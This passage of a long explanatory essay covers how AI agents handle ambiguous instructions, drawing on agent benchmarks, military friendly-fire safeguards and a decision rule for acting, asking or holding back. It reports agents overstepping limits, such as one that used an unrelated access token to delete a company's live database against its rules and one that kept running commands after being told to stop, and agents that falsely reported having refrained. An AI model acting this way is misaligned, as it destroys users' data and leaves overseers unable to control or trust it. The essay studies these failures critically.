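| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

These are shares of all runs. The range in the paper's summary, 55.8% to 67.8%, is more alarming because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 almost always acted, so it has both the most successes and the most oversteps, and a test that counted only successes would rank it first.

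Codex-5.1-mini asked for clarification three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, and they advise users to choose a harness with a built-in way to ask. Their results give this advice little support, because the model overstepped about as often in both harnesses. In Codex, it also succeeded less often and was less likely to report back without acting. An agent may be asking in cases where it would otherwise have done no harm, and still guessing in the others.

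Agents acted about as often when more damage was possible, in 64.0% of runs on a shared or live system compared with 65.5% of runs with a contained task. This suggests indifference to danger but doesn't quite establish it, because the versions that stated the action less clearly also contained hints that the system was live. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of acting in OpenCode fell from 61% to 31% between two adjacent levels of clarity, and it may have been reacting to those hints.

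Agents asked for clarification more often as instructions became vaguer about the object, but not consistently more often as they became vaguer about the intended action. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent that finds three matching branches has an obvious question to ask, which is which branch the user means, while an agent that doesn't know what the user wants to achieve has no question that definite.

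### The strongest models of late 2026

As of December 2026, none of the models in these experiments is among the strongest. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 software projects based on paid jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. In each project, the client's first message leaves out important requirements. The agent can question a simulated client without limit, then builds the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every test. A separate copy of the agent, given the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wanted.

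| Model | Projects that passed every test | Score on questions about the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With 100 projects each, the gaps between neighbouring models are too small to mean much.

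To measure how much the conversations helped, the researchers ran two of the weaker models under other conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The corresponding figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39%, and 71%. Being able to ask questions therefore closed somewhat more than half of the gap between the lowest and highest completion rates.

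Part of the rest probably comes from requirements that the agent never thought to ask about. An agent can't consider a requirement nobody has mentioned, just as the receiver couldn't consider a compound missing from the map. Agents also sometimes misunderstood the client's answers. Even after the client had fully explained a hidden requirement, agents answered wrongly about it 3% to 6% of the time, depending on the model. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its software met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when the agent explained it wrongly.

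The agents had instructions to clarify the requirements, and needless questions did not lower their scores. *SWE-Clar* is therefore good evidence that strong models can use a client's answers. It doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would stop and ask without being told to. *Ambig-DS* measured that in weaker models.

### Descriptions that are wrong

An instruction can also be clear but false. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in operations research, which uses mathematics to plan activities such as production and deliveries. In its example, a planner tells the system how much a factory can make in normal hours but forgets the scheduled overtime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that orders total 1,000 units, normal hours allow 800 and overtime allows another 200. The system will correctly calculate from what it was told that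 the factory should outsource 200 units, although the factory could make them in overtime.

She and her colleagues wrote 2,049 flawed descriptions of such problems, with verbal hints near the errors. For example, a user might say that the budget is "approximately 80" when it is really 100. The agent can infer from "approximately" that the figure may be wrong, but not what the right number is. If another sentence in the description gives the exact total, the agent can correct the budget by itself. Otherwise, it has to ask.

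In a first experiment, GPT-5.1 received one, two or three flawed descriptions of the same problem. It solved the problem much more often with several descriptions than with one, because the descriptions overlapped and one could expose an error in another. Asking the user also carries a risk, because researchers found that the agent must add the new facts without disturbing the parts of the description that were already right.

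In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave 30 business problems to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The models gave better recommendations after people cleared up the ambiguities in the problems, and improved most at keeping to the stated constraints. When a manager's directive rested on a flawed assumption, some models challenged it and others went along with it.

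There is less evidence about ambiguous questions on images. *MRAG-Suite* (Yuelyu Ji, 2025) included 200 ambiguous questions in a larger test of older models (Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-v1.6, Claude 3.5, Phi-4, Pixtral and InternVL3) and reported that ambiguity lowered accuracy substantially. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model chose one meaning of a question or blended several, as Gemini 3 Flash did with the bicycle columns.

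### Agents that deleted real data

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this account:

1. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in "staging", a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatch in the login details.
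2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.
4. It sent Railway a delete command with the volume's identifier. The volume held the live data, and Railway's system deleted it without asking for confirmation. The backups disappeared as well.

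The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked. This explanation is weaker evidence than the recorded command, because a language model can write a plausible reason for an action afterwards whether or not that reason produced it. If the explanation is right, the agent sent an exact identifier but was wrong about what it referred to, much like the captain of the Vincennes when he asked about track 4474.

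Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the command and adds that the company recovered all the data, which Crane did not yet know when writing. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. The company has since extended the delay to those commands. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

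Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as an example of an instruction with unstated scope. It fits poorly, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the agent apparently believed it was staying within the staging environment. The agent was wrong about what it was deleting, but it also disobeyed its orders. One of the rules it quoted was never to guess. Another was not to run destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover storage volumes, though its purpose clearly did. If the volume had contained only test data, the same disobedience would have done the company far less harm.

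In August 2026 a stronger model made a similar mistake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an earlier error. The agent's explanation was "Sorry, typo". A typing error and a mistaken belief about a folder are different failures, but listing the folder's contents before deleting it could have exposed either. A single incident can't show how often Claude Opus 5 does this.

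Other agents have disobeyed unambiguous orders. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. Crane wrote this in anger at Cursor, but also quotes a member of Cursor's team who admitted a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that should keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves. A clarifying question would not have helped this user, who needed Plan Mode to block the commands.

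## Deciding whether to act, ask or hold back

An AI agent that isn't sure which of two folders its user wants deleted can delete one, ask, or leave both alone. Similarly, a crew that isn't sure of its target can fire, ask, or hold fire. The best choice depends on how likely the object is to be the right one and how bad each mistake would be.

### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that the object is the right one, *B* the benefit of acting on it if it is, and *C* the harm of acting on it if it isn't. Asking costs *k*, in the same units. Suppose that holding back is worth 0, and that a question always settles the matter, so that whoever asks goes on to act only if the object is right. On average:

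- Acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C.
- Asking is worth pB − k.

Acting beats holding back when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

Asking is better than acting when k is less than (1 − p)C, the expected harm of guessing, and better than holding back when k is less than pB.

Suppose deleting an unneeded folder gives the user 1 unit of benefit, deleting live data does 100 units of harm, and having to answer a question does 0.1 units of harm. The agent is 95% sure it has the right folder.

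- Acting: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05
- Asking: 0.95 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.85
- Threshold for acting rather than holding back: 100 / 101, or about 99%

So an agent that is 95% sure would do better to leave both folders alone than to delete the one it thinks is more likely. Even above 99% it should ask if it can, because guessing becomes better than asking only at 99.9%. If it were less than 10% sure, asking "Is it this one?" would not be worth the interruption. "Which one is it?" is a better question because the answer identifies the right folder whether or not the agent's guess was correct, and asking is then worth B − k, or 0.9.

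The result changes if the mistake is easy to undo. With C = 1 instead of 100, the threshold for acting falls to 50%. At 95%, acting is worth 0.90 and asking is still worth 0.85, so the agent may as well act and tell the user what it assumed.

The rule depends heavily on *p*, which the agent has to estimate. An agent that is 99.95% confident but right only 95% of the time will act, and its decision will satisfy the formula. The controller near Kandahar who read out the Americans' own coordinates presumably had no doubt about them, so some checks have to take place even when nobody feels unsure.

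### How time pressure raises the cost of asking

The harm from asking a question includes whatever is lost during the wait. Suppose a ship's crew is 95% sure that an approaching object is a missile, and that being hit and shooting down a friendly aircraft would each do 100 units of harm. Firing without asking has an expected harm of 5. If checking takes a minute and gives a real missile an extra 10% chance of getting through, the expected harm of waiting is 0.95 × 0.10 × 100 = 9.5, so the crew should fire. If the object is further away and the extra chance is only 1%, the expected harm of waiting is 0.95, so the crew should check, even though the evidence about the object is the same.

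US doctrine on close air support, meaning air strikes near friendly ground troops, makes this trade-off in several places. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014, since revised) says a controller on the ground may ask the crew for updated coordinates after a confusing exchange, but must weigh that against the delay. Controllers should use the word "immediate" only in real emergencies, because it may lead everyone involved to drop tasks. They should also read the target briefing at a moderate pace, since a crew that can't keep up will need to hear it again.

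Under the same doctrine, when troops urgently request air support, silence from intermediate headquarters counts as consent. This saves time, but a headquarters may be silent because it never received the request.

Time pressure can also end without people noticing. Lewis and Ilachinski describe air strikes in Afghanistan that began when troops under fire called for help, then continued after the danger had passed. The crews had not gone through the approval process for an ordinary attack, which involved more careful thought about civilians nearby. Waiting had become less dangerous, but the crews were still acting as though it were very risky. Commanders later told forces to deal only with the immediate danger and to get approval before going any further.

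### What each safeguard can catch

The Joint Chiefs list the usual causes of friendly fire in close air support: people misidentify the target, describe or locate it wrongly, make a mistake in sending or copying the location, or lose track of the situation. Air and ground forces coordinate closely to prevent this. Brady (2020) notes that in most allied doctrine, the purpose of that coordination is to reduce the risk of fratricide or to make sure both sides mean the same target.

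The simplest safeguard is the read-back, in which the receiver repeats an instruction so that the sender can catch errors before anyone acts. Crews must read back the target's elevation, its location and any restrictions on the attack. When attacking a set of coordinates, they must read the figures from the aircraft's system or the weapon itself, if the equipment allows. Reading from a notepad would show that the crew had heard the coordinates correctly, but would not reveal a mistake in typing them into the system.

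NATO procedure adds the position of friendly troops to the read-back. An older NATO form in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Close Air Support* required crews to read back this item even if the entry was "None". Without that rule, a crew that heard no mention of friendly troops could not tell whether the controller knew of none nearby or had forgotten to mention them.

A read-back can't catch an error in the sender's original information, so the briefing pairs the location with a description of the target. The Joint Chiefs warn that coordinates alone may not be enough to identify a target, and that extra digits make a grid reference more precise but not more accurate. The controller and crew then compare what they can see. Controllers should ask questions with distinctive answers, such as what the crew has under its crosshairs. A crew looking at any truck would answer yes to "Do you see the truck?",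 an answer much like the wingman's "Tally two" over northern Iraq. The doctrine also discourages "That's your target" as ambiguous and prefers wording such as "The third vehicle is your target."

The controller also states the distance and direction from the target to the nearest friendly troops. This helps only if the controller knows where those troops are. On 23 March 2003, during the battle for Nasiriyah in southern Iraq, a Marine controller directed two A-10 aircraft against enemy positions without knowing that a company of Marines had moved ahead. According to CNA, the pilots heard that there were no friendly forces north of the bridge. Larkin's *Air-to-Ground Fratricide Reduction Technology* (2005) reports that the pilots attacked for 15 minutes and killed up to ten Marines, though investigators could not always separate American fire from enemy fire.

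Larkin, a US Air Force major, argued that procedures alone could not reduce such accidents further, and that militaries needed better equipment for locating and recognising friendly forces. Nasiriyah supports part of this argument, because careful repetition would not have told the controller about the missing company. But the equipment of the time also had gaps. Coalition ground forces used up to nine different tracking systems, many vehicles had no tracking system, and the displays lagged behind moving vehicles.

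Another safeguard is to check again just before acting. If a target is moving, the crew and controller should confirm its position relative to friendly troops and civilians as late as the situation allows, and the crew should read back any changes. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road and suspected a bomb. There was no need to attack at once, so the crew moved to another angle and saw that the diggers were children.

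Finally, forces can make some decisions in advance. Under the doctrine, they should agree on the conditions for an attack and rehearse what they will do when those conditions are met, so that nobody has to work out a threshold under fire.

| Safeguard | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back | The receiver misheard or mistyped | The sender was wrong |
| Location plus independent description | The location and the object don't match | Both sides hold the same false belief about the object |
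| Stating where friends are | The location is too close to friends | The sender doesn't know about some of them |
| Fresh look before acting | Something has changed | The right and wrong objects look alike |
| Deciding in advance | People improvise under pressure | The situation is one that nobody planned for |

### Two checks that read the same record

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a question always exposes a mistake. Suppose instead that each check misses 10% of wrong objects but never rejects a right one. The chance that two checks both miss an error is

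P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the checks are independent, this is 10% × 10% = 1%. If both read the same record, the second will miss everything the first missed, and the result is 10% × 100% = 10%. With the figures from the folder example and a cost of 0.1 for each check, the options compare as follows:

| Checks before acting | Wrong objects that get through | Average value |
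|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −4.05 |
| One | 10% | 0.35 |
| Two, independent | 1% | 0.70 |
| Two, same record | 10% | 0.25 |

Checking the same record again is worse than useless here, because it takes effort and finds no errors. It may also make people more confident, an effect not included in this table. At Minab, staff had reviewed the building several times without changing its entry.

People can be a shared source too. On 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, was expecting an attack when the crew of a Predator drone spotted two vehicles driving towards it. A third joined them later. CNA recounts that the crew watched for about three and a half hours as the vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and moved away to about 12 kilometres from the team. Analysts studying the drone's video told the crew that children were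 present, but the team never heard this. The analysts could not speak to the team directly, and the crew's own descriptions made the group sound more threatening.

Helicopters then attacked the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties, and stopped when the pilots saw brightly coloured clothing of the kind Afghan women wear. The ground team and the helicopter crews were both relying on what the Predator crew had told them, so they were not separate checks on the target. There had been plenty of time to ask, and a direct line to the analysts would have been more useful than another hour of watching.

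### The changes in Afghanistan

The best evidence that such safeguards work outside an exercise comes from Afghanistan. In May 2009, an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians, by the US estimate. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the international force, then changed how it planned and carried out operations. Planners paid more attention to risks to civilians and looked for alternatives to heavy weapons. One unit began positioning snipers beforehand so that it would not have to call in air strikes on buildings if it came under fire. Forces also studied normal daily life in an area so that they were less likely to mistake it for preparations for an attack.

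Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year and kept falling, though mistakes still happened. The rate per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. CNA found no apparent harm to the missions and no increase in casualties among the force's own troops. It attributes much of the improvement to making decisions earlier, so that soldiers had fewer to make under immediate pressure.

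Some of the rules had gaps that commanders discovered only later. Under the 2009 guidance, leaders had to limit air strikes on residential compounds and similar places. Forces became more careful about compounds, but several strikes still hit gatherings of people outdoors. Commanders had named a type of building when their concern was the civilians inside, and they had to clarify this in later guidance.

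Forces also stopped firing warning shots, a safeguard that had been working, after the shots harmed civilians in a few cases. The total harm went up. A warning shot is a risky way to ask a driver to stop, but soldiers at a checkpoint had few other ways to ask. Without it, they more often had to choose between shooting at the car and letting it come closer.

It is hard to say how much of the 20% fall came from the reforms. The force introduced several changes at once, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of any one safeguard, and there was no comparison group. Rates of civilian harm also depend on where the fighting is, the kind of operation and whether the enemy hides among civilians. The tracking was imperfect, and the 20% covers all civilian harm, not just harm from misidentification. CNA had also advised the force on the changes it was assessing. Still, it is plausible that the reforms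 helped, because earlier measures between 2006 and 2008 had failed to stop the rise, and the later ones followed a study of what was going wrong.

### When holding back is the mistake

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit the living quarters of Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two anonymous officials who said troops might have confused it with an American drone that was returning to the base then. If so, their error was the reverse of the one in the Patriot shootdowns, and a rule that made crews more reluctant to fire would have made theirs more likely.

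Later findings point to a different error. The Washington Post (2025) obtained a copy of the Army's full investigation, with more than half of it withheld, and gives this sequence:

1. Shortly after 4 a.m., the base received a report that militias had been discussing a drone attack on social media. The second-in-command told the watch team to stay vigilant.
2. At about 5:31, an unknown object appeared on the radar, approaching from the south. The team and its camera were following the American drone as it came in to land.
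3. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or ordered people to take cover.
4. At 5:35, the drone struck.

The watch team told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens. They remembered two objects, which they had judged to be birds or too far away to matter. One of these may have been the drone, in which case they did misidentify it, but as a bird or a distant object. The American drone probably distracted them. The investigation, as the *Post* describes it, doesn't support the officials' first explanation.

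The decision rule has to treat holding back differently here, because doing nothing could get people killed. The simplest way is to count the harm prevented as part of *B*. If getting everyone into bunkers before an attack has a benefit of 100, and waking 350 people for nothing does a harm of 1, the threshold for sounding the alarm is 1 / 101, or about 1%. Shooting down an unknown drone might need more confidence, since it could be American. If losing an American drone is a harm of 10, the threshold is 10 / 110, or about 9%. Both are far below the 99% for deleting the folder. The alarm was the more important choice at Tower 22, which had only electronic defences against drones after the Army turned down its request for a system that could shoot them down.

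That doesn't mean the crew should have sounded the alarm for every dot on the screen. If only one unknown object in 10,000 were an attack and each one set off an alarm, people would soon stop running to the bunkers. But the warning that morning had raised the probability, and a closer look at the object would have taken very little effort. The investigators also found that the team was unsure who could decide. An enlisted leader was in charge of the night shift instead of an officer, and the crew did not feel fully able to make important decisions. A rule agreed in advance, with a named person allowed to sound the alarm, might have helped more than a better estimate of *p*.

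No decision rule helps if the sensors pick up nothing. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, and the Army's investigation found that it evaded the defences undetected, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). The watch team at Tower 22, by contrast, had four minutes and an object on the screen.

### What developers tell their models

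OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these documents address this choice without giving numbers. The companies revise them, so the details here come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* as it stood in 2025 and the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026.

In ordinary conversation, OpenAI wants its models to attempt an answer before asking questions, unless the request is very unclear or the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. When they answer, they should make their best guess and, ideally, state their main assumptions. Deciding whether to ask in this way is close to comparing *k* with (1 − p)C. For actions that are hard to reverse, OpenAI tells models to avoid those with the worst consequences, take precautions such as making a backup, and check with the user if they are seriously unsure whether the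 user would approve. They should also tell the user about side effects and stay within the limits the user has agreed to.

Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too freely, and to seek clarification when something is genuinely ambiguous. It is more explicit about the drawbacks of waiting. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask a question while continuing other work, or make clear, reversible choices. A pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. If another agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat this as a report that someone approved, and should check important approvals against other information. That last instruction is the closest either company comes to asking for an independent check.

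The difference matters most when a model is confident and wrong. OpenAI's wording makes the model's own doubt one of the main reasons to check with the user, so a model that has no doubt may go ahead. Anthropic's wording also makes the type of action a reason to pause, which is closer to the mandatory read-back. But a model may not follow its developer's guidance. Three months after Anthropic published the constitution, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the PocketOS database without asking. In the experiments in the previous section, agents also often guessed when they could have asked, even though answers usually improved their results.

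### An instruction with the safeguards built in

Users can put some of these safeguards into the instruction itself. In the example from the first section, a user types "delete the old backup", and the disk holds a two-year-old folder called "backup" and last week's copy, "backup-old". A safer version might be:

> On the office server, delete the folder /data/backup. It should hold about 40 gigabytes of accounts from December 2024 and no newer files. Keep /data/backup-old, which is last week's copy. Before you delete anything, look inside the folder and send me its full path, its size and the date of its newest file, as the server reports them now. Then wait for my answer. If anything differs from what I've written, or another folder also fits, delete nothing and tell me what you found. If I haven't replied by 6 p.m., leave everything as it is. Once I agree, check the newest date again, then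 move the folder to /data/trash and keep it there for 30 days.

The instruction gives both a location and a description, so the agent can check one against the other. If someone started working in the folder last month, the date of the newest file will show it. Naming the folder to keep serves the same purpose as stating where friendly forces are. The agent reads the request back using what the server reports, which tells the user more than repeating the request would. It then checks the date again in case anything changed while the user was thinking. The user has also decided in advance how the agent should interpret no reply.

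The description is an independent check only if the user knows those details from somewhere else. If they copied the location, date and size from one outdated list, all three could be wrong together. The instruction could also fail to cover a program that reads the folder every month without changing any files in it.

Removing a scratch file wouldn't need this much detail, and the last step may make some of it unnecessary even here. If the folder stays in the trash for 30 days, a wrong choice might take the user a few minutes to undo instead of destroying the data. In the earlier figures, that would lower *C* from 100 to about 1, so an agent that was 95% sure could move the folder without asking first and say which one it had moved.

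## How far the military record applies to AI agents

The safeguards in the instruction for deleting the old backup are taken from air strikes. Using them makes sense only if agents delete the wrong folder in much the same way that crews hit the wrong building, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

### Clear goals and faulty perception

In most of the incidents, the attackers had a clear goal, such as stopping missiles, and only their perception failed. An agent given an unclear instruction may read every file correctly and still be unable to tell what its user wants.

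People usually state a goal by describing an object and saying what to do with it. Whoever receives the goal has to match the description to something in the world, and a recipient who gets the match wrong acts on the wrong object. The Patriot computer classified anything that met its stored criteria as a missile. Similarly, an agent that relies on a company's inventory takes "the unused server" to mean whichever server the inventory lists as unused.

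*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated environments on pairs of tasks that differed in a single detail, so that the agent should go ahead in one version and refuse or ask in the other. In one pair, the user wants a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a privacy policy and tells the agent to check that a certain file is that draft. In the altered version, the file's own data gives the version as 2024 but the official registry lists 2025. The user's goal is clear in both versions, and the only doubt is whether the file fits the description. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories of problem, and the 17 models on average handled both versions correctly in 28% of those pairs.

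The military record is less useful when the goal itself is unclear, as when an agent knows what to predict but not how its predictions will be scored. None of the incidents described here resulted from that kind of doubt. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents with incomplete or ambiguous tasks, suggests that unclear goals and broken constraints also need different remedies. It estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would raise the share of work that agents complete by about 15 percentage points but do much less to stop them from breaking the user's constraints. Most of the military failures look more like broken constraints, because the attack went ahead and hit something it should have spared, much as an agent might finish its task but damage nearby files.

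### Time to ask

Soldiers may have seconds to decide, whereas an agent can usually stop and message its user. But haste doesn't explain all the military mistakes. The gunship crew at Kunduz watched the hospital for more than an hour, and staff had years to correct the entry for the school at Minab.

An agent also has less reason to hurry than a soldier, because it is not under fire. A coding agent that waits usually loses only time. The Brookings commentary on the Patriot shootdowns cites a proposal by Larry Lewis to use this advantage in weapons: an uncrewed system could wait or move closer for a better look, and its owners would accept that the enemy might destroy it.

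Even so, the earlier experiments showed that agents often guess when they could ask. They also don't seem to become more careful when their actions have consequences. Liu and colleagues tested agents on tasks where the right course was to hold back, and the agents held back in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of tasks that only called for information.

There is some evidence that agents can do better. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. Developers can also train agents to ask. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question 85.6% of the time when instructions were vague. Across vague and clear instructions together, it judged correctly whether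 it needed to ask 84% of the time.

Stopping to ask a question causes longer delays as tasks get longer. If an agent stops at midnight with a question and its user wakes at eight, the work is delayed by eight hours. People also watch long tasks less closely. In the Anthropic study, some form of human oversight covered 87% of an agent's actions in simple tasks but 67% in complex ones.

*LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with missing information. In trials where the agent asked at least one question, GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification 38% of the time, while Gemini models asked for too little 31% of the time. Unnecessary questions annoy the user, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that the answers can also fill the agent's context with information it can't use.

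### Context can mislead too

The Patriot computer applied fixed criteria and could not take into account that British jets were flying home. A language model can read a flight schedule, or work out from an earlier message which folder the user means. This ability to use context is probably the best reason to expect agents to avoid some of the military's mistakes.

However, context also gave people the expectations that misled them. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, including seven children. The military had seen the aid worker load jugs of water into a car and believed they were explosives. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias. An observer who had never heard of car bombs would have had little reason to suspect the jugs. The article suggests that software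 trained on earlier wars may have matched the scene to a car-bomb pattern. Because it also says that outsiders cannot know how the military chose the target, the case is better evidence about people than about software.

Language models get similar expectations from their training. In an example from *ClarEval*, a user asks an agent to "clean up" some data, and the agent assumes this means deleting every row with a missing value. Programmers often mean that, so the guess is reasonable, but this user may have wanted to keep the rows and correct the spelling. Assumptions like this were the most common failure when the agent had only one turn to respond.

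Reading a warning doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it, either. In some of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after seeing the reason in a tool's output. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. The A-10 pilots near Basra had likewise noticed the orange panels before they fired.

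### What a few selected cases can support

The military cases are few and selected, so they can show how a mistake arises and gets past the checks, but not how often this happens. Tests are needed to measure how often it happens with AI agents.

Those tests can include cases where going ahead was right, which a board of inquiry lacks. *AgentAbstain* pairs each task that an agent should complete with one where it should hold back. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair, and one that decides at random gets at most 25% of pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. The agents completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed but held back in only 59% of those where they should have held back. These figures aren't error rates for ordinary work, because half of the tasks contained a reason to stop.

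Stronger models have since come out and may do better, but progress between generations has been uneven. Claude models improved at holding back by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

### When copies share a mistake

Agents could also be worse than soldiers because many copies of one model can make the same mistake. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) argues that the failure behind the Tornado's loss was confined to one Patriot battery, whereas today every system running the same AI model would repeat it. This overstates the contrast, since two batteries with the same type of system misread the Navy jet eleven days later. But a company can run a thousand copies of one model on the same instruction, so a misreading could be repeated many more times.

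Suppose a company tells agents to delete the old records of 1,000 customers, one customer per agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of deleting the wrong records. If the errors are independent, the average is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 per batch. The standard deviation, a measure of how far batches typically stray from the average, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

so fewer than two batches in 1,000 would have more than 20 errors. Now suppose that all the copies read "old" the same way, and that their shared reading has a 1% chance of being wrong. The average is still 10, but it now comes from 99 batches with no errors and one in which every customer loses the wrong records. The table adds a mixture of the two, in which half of the average comes from a shared misreading.

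| | Average errors per batch | Typical batch | Chance of at least one error | Chance that all 1,000 go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 | About 10 errors | Over 99.9% | Practically zero |
| Shared error | 10 | No errors | 1% | 1% |
| Mixture | 10 | About 5 errors | 99.4% | 0.5% |

The company has reason to prefer one row to another if losing many records at once does more harm per record than losing a few. It might be able to apologise to ten customers and rebuild their records by hand, but losing all 1,000 could put it out of business.

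A shared error is also harder to anticipate. After 50 batches, the company would have a 60% chance of never having seen a mistake, and might conclude that the agents were perfect. But when a shared reading is wrong, the first task already contains the mistake, so checking that task properly before starting the other 999 reduces the worst case from 1,000 wrong deletions to one. With independent errors, checking the first task would reveal almost nothing about the rest.

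Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies fail together, using questions with two possible answers. The errors of copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.7, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the copies always fail together. They converted this into an effective number of independent judges:

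N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.7, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and so are 1,000. For different models the correlation fell to 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Part of the correlation came from the training stage in which developers steer a model towards preferred answers, which raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model.

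These were mostly small models answering quiz questions about common misconceptions, so the figures may not carry over to agents deleting records. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, which suggests that buying models from different companies may not help much. But some of that agreement is unavoidable, because an unlikely event will surprise every sensible forecaster. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway.

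Copies of an agent don't always interpret an instruction the same way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that when an instruction is ambiguous, the same agent may follow different reasonable strategies on different runs. The mixture row of the table is therefore probably the most realistic, though nobody knows the right proportions.

### Speed and invisible errors

In one incident reported in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which make a folder stored in one place appear in another. If so, the agent may have deleted what it found under the right name without detecting that the files belonged elsewhere. When American cavalry fired on the engineers in 1991, more than seven minutes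 passed between the first shots and the fatal ones, but a user would have to be watching already to stop an agent in under two minutes.

Simulated tests include faster and costlier mistakes. In *AgentAbstain*, three models wrongly tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them.

A wrong result may also look correct. In the tests by Stoisser and colleagues, the scoring software accepted submissions as valid even when their models predicted the wrong column. The agent's own report can be false too. In 2.6% of the runs in which Liu and colleagues' agents should have held back, the agent went ahead and then claimed that it had refrained, which would have misled a manager who read only the final message.

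### What is easier with software

Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had no recording of the crew's internal voice circuit, but the program that runs an AI agent can record every command and its result. An article in Small Wars Journal says defence contracts should require such logs for military AI, in a form that nobody can alter.

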